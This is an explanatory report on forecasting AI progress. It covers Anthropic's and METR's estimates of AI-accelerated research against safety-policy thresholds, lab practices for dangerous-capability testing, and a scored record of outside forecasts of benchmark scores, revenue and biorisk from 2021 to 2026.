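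Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI had about quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model estimated that it multiplied their output by about 12 on average. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

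*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect automation in real research either. It proposes tracking measures such as capital's share of research spending. If a lab spends more of its budget on computing and less on people while its progress continues, that is a sign of automation, and it doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity.

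### The twofold-acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for self-accelerating AI research at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The company needs to know when it reaches this point because models could then gain dangerous abilities faster than staff can prepare protections.

Anthropic tests for the threshold with its own version of the ECI, a use that hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces to the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, according to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the public and internal benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

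The test compares the index's recent growth with its earlier growth. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimates from two system cards, the documents that labs publish with new models. The estimate in the Claude Opus 5.5 card is that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and the estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card is about 1.7 times. In September, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold.

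A ratio of growth rates depends heavily on the newest models. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a year at twice that pace would add three points more than a year at 1.7 times that pace, and a few unusually good or bad results could move the latest model's score that far. A single jump can also look like faster growth. thezvi concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that capabilities made one leap with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. In that case, the doubled pace would not be sustained.

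METR had better evidence because its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to internal data, including results for three models whose training ended between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's index alone, the estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included the newer, unreleased models. Those models make the single-leap explanation less likely, since the index kept rising quickly after Mythos.

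METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace was 20% higher, the overall factor would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

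The higher estimates put Anthropic's finding in doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report for August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

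The published evidence can't settle whether Anthropic is right, because METR's interval includes values far enough below two to support Anthropic, but a factor of two is also well inside it. For a warning system, this uncertainty matters more than the best estimate, because a system that waited until the whole interval was above two would react long after the doubling had probably begun.

According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which was too low if he meant the same quantity. Amodei's forecast about code at the same company was too high, so the other errors don't show a general tendency to underestimate AI.

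### Forecasts in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks define levels of capability at which a model needs stronger protection, so a lab has to forecast when a model will reach a level. At Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for example, a model could let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that otherwise take a doctorate in virology. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic "may actually hit that this year". Two months later Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Amodei was right about when Anthropic would need to apply the protections, though Anthropic never established that this model had reached the level.

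OpenAI acted on a similarly incomplete finding in August 2026. Preliminary evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. The next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. An accurate forecast of how the restrictions would affect OpenAI's research would have had to distinguish Astra-class models from others.

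The labs also have to decide how often to test. The first versions of their frameworks tied the frequency of testing to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at every doubling, and Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a three-month interval to catch improvements made after pretraining.

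Anthropic combined its testing interval with a safety margin. If a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of D, Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at D/6. A model that passes without a warning is then below D/6, and the next test comes at no more than four times the model's effective compute, which is below 2D/3. The warning should therefore come before the model is dangerous. This works only if the lab has correctly forecast how early the warning signs appear. If they first appear at D/3, a model could pass a test just below that point and exceed D before the next one.

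All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic now makes its case in risk reports, including one in February 2026 and one in August. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. The August report assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and the company finished training two more by October. At twice the old pace, the six months between reports bring as much progress as a year used to, so an interval that was once short enough may now be too long.

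Google DeepMind made its forecasts more explicit in 2024. It published tests of its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and copying themselves to other computers, along with commissioned forecasts of when models would do well on those tests. Such forecasts can be checked only if the lab runs the same tests on later models, with a comparable setup, and publishes the scores. General news of progress in hacking is not enough. If a lab replaces a test that has become too easy with a harder one, it may learn more about safety but leave the old forecast unchecked.

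### Predictions that stay inside the labs

Labs also make forecasts they don't publish. Anthropic showed METR forecasts of future models' results, among other material, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't tell how accurate the company's forecasts have been or whether its managers relied on them.

Labs may publish mainly the forecasts that came true. If a lab makes ten predictions and publishes only the four that come true, its public record is perfect and its real success rate is 40%. OpenAI registered its prediction of GPT-4's coding scores in advance, so it could not adjust the prediction afterwards. But it published the prediction together with the results, so it could still choose whether to publish it at all. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes public information on the automation of AI research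 as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

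His argument is stronger for the causes of the speed-up than for the forecasts. A predicted benchmark score reveals little about how a lab trains its models, especially once the model is on sale. A lab could give an outside evaluator a dated list of predictions before each large training run, and the evaluator could publish all of them, including the wrong ones, when the model comes out.

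## How outside forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

Forecasts made outside the labs are better documented than the labs' own. Since 2019, the organisers of several contests, panels and surveys have collected dated, numerical predictions about AI and published how they turned out.

### How to score a forecast

In most of these exercises, a forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible scores. The simplest check compares the outcome with the median, the score that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below. For a group, organisers usually take the median of the individual medians. If that is 60% and the outcome is 70%, the forecast was ten percentage points too low. This comparison shows the direction of the error but doesn't account for how sure the forecasters were.

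Coverage measures how often outcomes fall inside forecasters' ranges, compared with their stated confidence. If someone gives 90% ranges for many questions, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them. A much lower share means the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage is informative only over many questions, because even a good forecaster's 90% range misses one time in ten. It also doesn't penalise vague forecasts, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the score.

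Another method looks at the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose Ann gave an event a 10% chance, Ben gave it 40%, and it happened. Their Brier scores (squared errors) are 0.81 and 0.36, and lower is better. Their logarithmic scores, ln p, are −2.30 and −0.92, and higher is better. The logarithmic score has no lower limit as p approaches zero, so it punishes people severely for calling something nearly impossible. For quantities such as benchmark scores, the forecasting site Metaculus has used a version of the form

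score = log(f(x)/u)

Here f(x) is the probability density that the forecaster placed at the outcome x, and u is the density of a forecast spread evenly over the whole permitted range. A forecast that scores zero therefore did no better than one made with no knowledge of the outcome.

### Mathematics problems and exam questions, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model recognises actions in videos,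 and a version of CIFAR-10 that measures how well an image classifier handles pictures altered to deceive it.

When the contest opened, the best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The other two fell inside, with video recognition at 75.3% against an expected 73.0%, and the score on the altered pictures at 66.6% against an expected 70.4%. If the ranges were well calibrated and the four questions were independent, two or more results would fall outside only about 5% of the time. However, MATH and MMLU are not independent, because a better language model scores higher on both.

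The size of the error on MATH depended largely on the date the forecasting question closed. That same day, the developers of the model Minerva announced that it had raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The longer-range forecasts would have been too low even with an earlier closing date. The contestants expected a MATH score of 52% by June 2025, and Minerva nearly reached that three years early. Steinhardt had thought this forecast surprisingly optimistic. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Small prizes, averaging about $20 per person per question, and software that prevented very wide ranges may partly explain the Hypermind contestants' errors.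 Samotsvety had neither problem but expected slower progress than the contestants did.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other people's. The MATH outcome was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he was slightly too high. The MMLU outcome was at the 66th percentile, so he was somewhat too low. He judged that Metaculus users had done slightly better. According to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, the Metaculus median for MMLU was 83%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

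Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU score by a wide margin. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that a combination of two existing models would already score about 74%. They did better on MATH, where the result fell within their fairly narrow forecast range. Steinhardt ranked them last of the groups he compared, but he had only two questions to compare them on and included himself in the ranking.

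The rules of the MATH question also affected its outcome. The paper with the 69.6% score included a method that improved the result by about 10%, but the method did not count because it used training data that the rules excluded. Forecasters therefore had to predict both how good the models would be and which results the judges would accept.

### Benchmarks compared with other indicators

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019, with 111 questions and prize money. Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023 in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Besides benchmark scores, these questions covered computing power, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

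For each question, Prieto looked up the percentile at which the outcome fell in the crowd's final forecast. Across all 69 questions, these percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 100, as they would be for an unbiased crowd, because opposite errors cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of papers. Its economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

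Open Philanthropy published the analysis with reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI advanced quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

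The crowd's average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions on Metaculus. About 70% of its forecasts scored above zero, but even a perfect forecaster would sometimes score below zero. For the sum of two dice, for example, someone who knows the exact probabilities does worse than someone who gives every sum the same probability whenever the sum is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12, which is a third of the time. Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate when a question had longer to run, or more accurate when more people forecast it.

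### The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gathered 169 people between June and October 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI or biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025.

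Four of those outcomes concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to what happened. Superforecasters had given the MATH result a 9.3% chance and experts 21.4%. The figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

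The average probability given to the four outcomes was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts. One event with a 25% chance is not very surprising, but all four happened. If they were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 500 for this. Better language models contributed to all four, so they were not independent, and the experts' record is less bad than that figure suggests. The superforecasters did worse on every question, giving each outcome between a quarter and a half of the probability that the experts did.

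Part of the difference came from who had heard the latest results. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. According to Steinhardt, they had failed to predict Minerva, which had just reached 50%, while some experts may have heard of it in time. Someone who took part in both this tournament and the Hypermind contest commented on his article that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they already knew GPT-4's result, many months before the public did. Some of the other participants may therefore have been forecasting a score that a lab had already measured.

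Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Typical individuals in both did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate on the AI questions, so its overall success is of little use for deciding how to forecast benchmarks. The success of the trend rule is more relevant, because extrapolating the trend is the obvious alternative to asking a panel.

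The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

### The 2025 survey

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer. The website AI Digest collected them from 421 people, starting in December 2024, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group like this is more likely than the superforecasters of 2022 to expect rapid progress.

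The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 0 matches the code supplied at the start and 1 matches a strong human solution. The group predicted a best score of 1.1, and the outcome was 1.13. On FrontierMath it predicted 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. Its forecasts were too low for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions (62%, against an outcome of 82%), and for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60%, against 72.6%). Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high (88%, against 80.9%).

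The OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. The OSWorld error was nearly twice as large in percentage points, but both errors were about 0.55 on the logit scale, which accounts for the difficulty of gaining further points near the top. The Cybench error was about 1.0 on the same scale.

Some participants also gave 80% ranges. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence of how the same people would do on other questions, because the ranges all covered the same five outcomes, and one unexpected model release could have made most of the ranges for a benchmark miss.

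The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate overall, but early respondents tended to guess too low and later ones too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median among those who answered afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined median was so close partly because of how many people answered before and after the announcement.

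Several of the outcomes are also less exact than they look:

- On FrontierMath, participants saw OpenAI's own figure of about 24% for o3, but the question resolved by Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.
- The RE-Bench outcome comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would make the forecast too low.
- OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. Epoch first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%.
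- On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch doubted that faulty tasks had held the scores down. OpenAI's audit, published soon afterwards, found serious faults in about 16% of the tasks, so 88% may have been out of honest reach.

The participants also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons. OpenAI raised all three risk levels. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A question about persuasion had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category.

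The group's largest error was its forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion. The group also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

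Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. An accurate forecast of next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that a person's longer-term views are right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a successor survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and its questions resolve at the end of the year.

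### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A year after the AI Digest participants had come close, LEAP's experts were still too cautious. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes their forecasts from November and December 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

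The forecast was plainly too low, but the test was tiny. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% about two. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some model could already solve. By the usual formula, the standard error of its score is about 12 percentage points. The question also concerned the best score of any model, and when many models take a small test, the best score tends to be a lucky one, so forecasters should expect the record to be higher than the best model's true ability.

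In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from members of the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

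The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months, which matched METR's long-run trend but was much slower than its estimates for recent years. Starting from Mythos's level, the horizon would reach nearly 7 hours by the end of December if it kept doubling every seven months, and about 12 hours if it doubled every four. The forecast can be right only if progress almost stops, or if METR can no longer measure it. The panel's median forecast for when models would reach 8 hours at 80% success was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

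### Virology tests and laboratory work

The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) two studies of biological risk were wrong in opposite directions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* draws on forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected no model to match a top team of virologists on this test until 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey.

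*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The median expert forecaster had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if models reached capabilities such as this level of performance.

In the other study, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial in which people attempted real laboratory tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the models were less useful than most had expected. The median forecast for performance with language models in mid-2025 was 27%, but the actual figure was 5%. Forecasters also overestimated the internet-only group, though by less,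 predicting 12% when the actual figure was 7%. Superforecasters were more accurate in this study than the biosecurity and virology experts.

Forecasts for the written test were about five years too late, and forecasts for the laboratory trial were too high. Similarly, in the Metaculus tournament, progress exceeded the forecasts on benchmarks but not on other measures. This pattern did not hold in the 2025 survey, where forecasts were close on several benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

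### Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she concluded she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had overestimated the scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before o3 appeared.

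Her main prediction for 2026, made on 14 January, was that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The longest at the time was just under 5 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her median in case growth had sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

By early March, Cotra's forecast already looked too low to her. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she cites METR's uncertain estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, but relies more on the model's results on individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person longer than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

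The horizon forecast may never be checked precisely, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure a horizon that long. Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check. She predicted that the best score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, and at the recent pace of 14 or 15 points a year, the best score would reach about 171 by the end of the year. Her index forecast would then be close and her horizon forecast much too low, although both describe general progress over the same year.

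Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought models had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She therefore expected about four successes on the easier list and one on the harder. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with two AI models doing much of the checking:

- **Games:** models had finished two Pokémon games, as she expected, but had not matched top players of Slay the Spire 2.
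- **Event planning:** she could not tell whether a model could organise a child's birthday party. No model was close to organising a wedding.
- **Video:** a coherent four-minute film seemed near, but she had no good example of one. Nor had a model made a film of festival quality.
- **Game design:** models could probably make a simple story game, but not a very good ten-hour one.
- **Mathematics:** several systems had a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem. Models had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, though readers doubted that they could write the papers on their own.

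With more than four months left, models had clearly succeeded at two tasks on the easier list and probably at a third, and had arguably succeeded at one on the harder list. Cotra's impression was that models were reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That range is too exact for a sample of ten tasks with several doubtful verdicts, and most of the surprise came from mathematics. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She also says that people whose judgment she respects told her in January that her predictions were too optimistic.

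### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It gives each measure a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means it was half as fast. It puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

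The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was among the clearest misses in the AI 2027 scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. AI also sped up software research less than the scenario assumed, mostly because the scenario's estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025 was later lowered. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

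The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The graders averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew nearly as fast as predicted. The graders preferred the lower figures because computing power is a less direct sign of progress in capabilities. That is reasonable, but they made the choice after the results were known.

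The accuracy of the scenario's time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the scenario's own timeline model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published in April 2025. The published curve was faster because of an error.

In August 2026 the forecasters graded the scenario again, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the improvement came from removing the old predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. The largest error was now about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the poll they used. They also noted that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, although the scenario has this happening by mid-2026.

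A scenario's dates can also differ from what its authors expect. Co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast for an AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030, whereas the scenario has one in March 2027. Two others on the project's staff, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, ranked 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest ranking, although both were too optimistic about RE-Bench.

### How much weight the record can bear

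The record contains fewer independent tests than forecasts, so counting each forecast separately would count the same surprise several times. Steinhardt's contest, Metaculus and FRI's tournament all included forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, and the scores of a few models, chiefly Minerva, GPT-4 and o3, determined many of the outcomes.

Each exercise also had different forecasters. The AI Digest group came closer than the tournament's superforecasters had, but it included many people who already expected fast progress, and it had to look only a year ahead. Some of the tournament's AI outcomes arrived almost three years after the forecasts. The AI Digest group's better result therefore doesn't show that people learned from earlier mistakes. LEAP's experts had more recent evidence than either group, yet their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro proved far too low within weeks.

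Steinhardt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project also graded their own forecasts. All three published their reasoning and admitted large errors, but they chose which comparisons to emphasize.

In the table below, a forecast counts as close if it was within five percentage points of the outcome for benchmark scores, or within 10% of the outcome for other numerical forecasts. For dates and probabilities, "too low" means that progress came sooner than expected.

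| Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Close |
| | Altered pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Close |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low |
| Metaculus users | MMLU, June 2023 | 83% | 86.4% | Close |
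| Metaculus tournament | Benchmarks | Various | Above forecasts | Too low |
| | Computing power and papers | Various | Below forecasts | Too high |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | Four AI outcomes, superforecasters | 9.7% average chance | All happened | Too low |
| | Four AI outcomes, experts | 24.6% average chance | All happened | Too low |
| FRI virology study | Models match a top team | 2030 | 2025 | Too low |
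| FRI laboratory study | Performance with language models | 27% | 5% | Too high |
| AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| | Revenue of three labs | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
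| | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Close |
| | Overall pace in 2025 | 1 | About 0.65 | Too high |
| LEAP, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by May | Probably too low |
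| | Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 | 167 in September | Probably close |

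## Why many benchmark forecasts were too low

Of the 25 forecasts in the table above, 13 were too low or probably too low, and five were too high. Forecasters and their critics have offered several explanations for the low forecasts. If an explanation is right, some kinds of forecast should have failed more often than others, so the record can help show which causes mattered.

### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

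Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while models can do only the easiest tasks, quickly once models can handle tasks of average difficulty, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. A forecast made near the bottom of the curve will therefore be too low if it assumes that scores will keep rising by the same number of points each year.

Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is 2%, and 5% six months later. A straight line adds three points every six months. On the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, and the two scores are −3.89 and −2.94. Adding 0.95 every six months and converting the results back into percentages gives a very different forecast:

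| Six-month periods after the 5% score | Straight line | Straight line on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12% |
| 2 | 11% | 26% |
| 3 | 14% | 47% |
| 4 | 17% | 70% |

Near the top of the scale, the straight line is too high instead of too low. If a score rises from 80% to 88% in one period, the straight line reaches an impossible 104% two periods later, while the logit line reaches 96%.

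When scores start very low, the logit method's forecasts are sensitive to small differences in those scores. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer would have raised the first score from 2% to 3% and lowered the forecast for the fourth period from 70% to 31%.

If straight-line thinking were the main cause, forecasts would be too low when models' starting scores were low and too high when they were high. The record mostly fits this pattern. Forecasts were too low for MATH (starting score 7%), OSWorld (24.5%) and Cybench (35%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (above 50%). The main exception is Hypermind's 2023 forecast for MMLU, which was far too low even though the best score was already 67.5%.

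But many forecasters expected progress to speed up. The contestants who forecast 12.7% on MATH for June 2022 also forecast 52% for June 2025, so their expected gains grew from about 6 points in the first year to an average of 13 points a year after that. They allowed for the curve's S shape but underestimated how fast scores would rise. On the logit scale, they expected a steady rise of roughly 0.7 a year, while the actual rise in the first year was 2.6.

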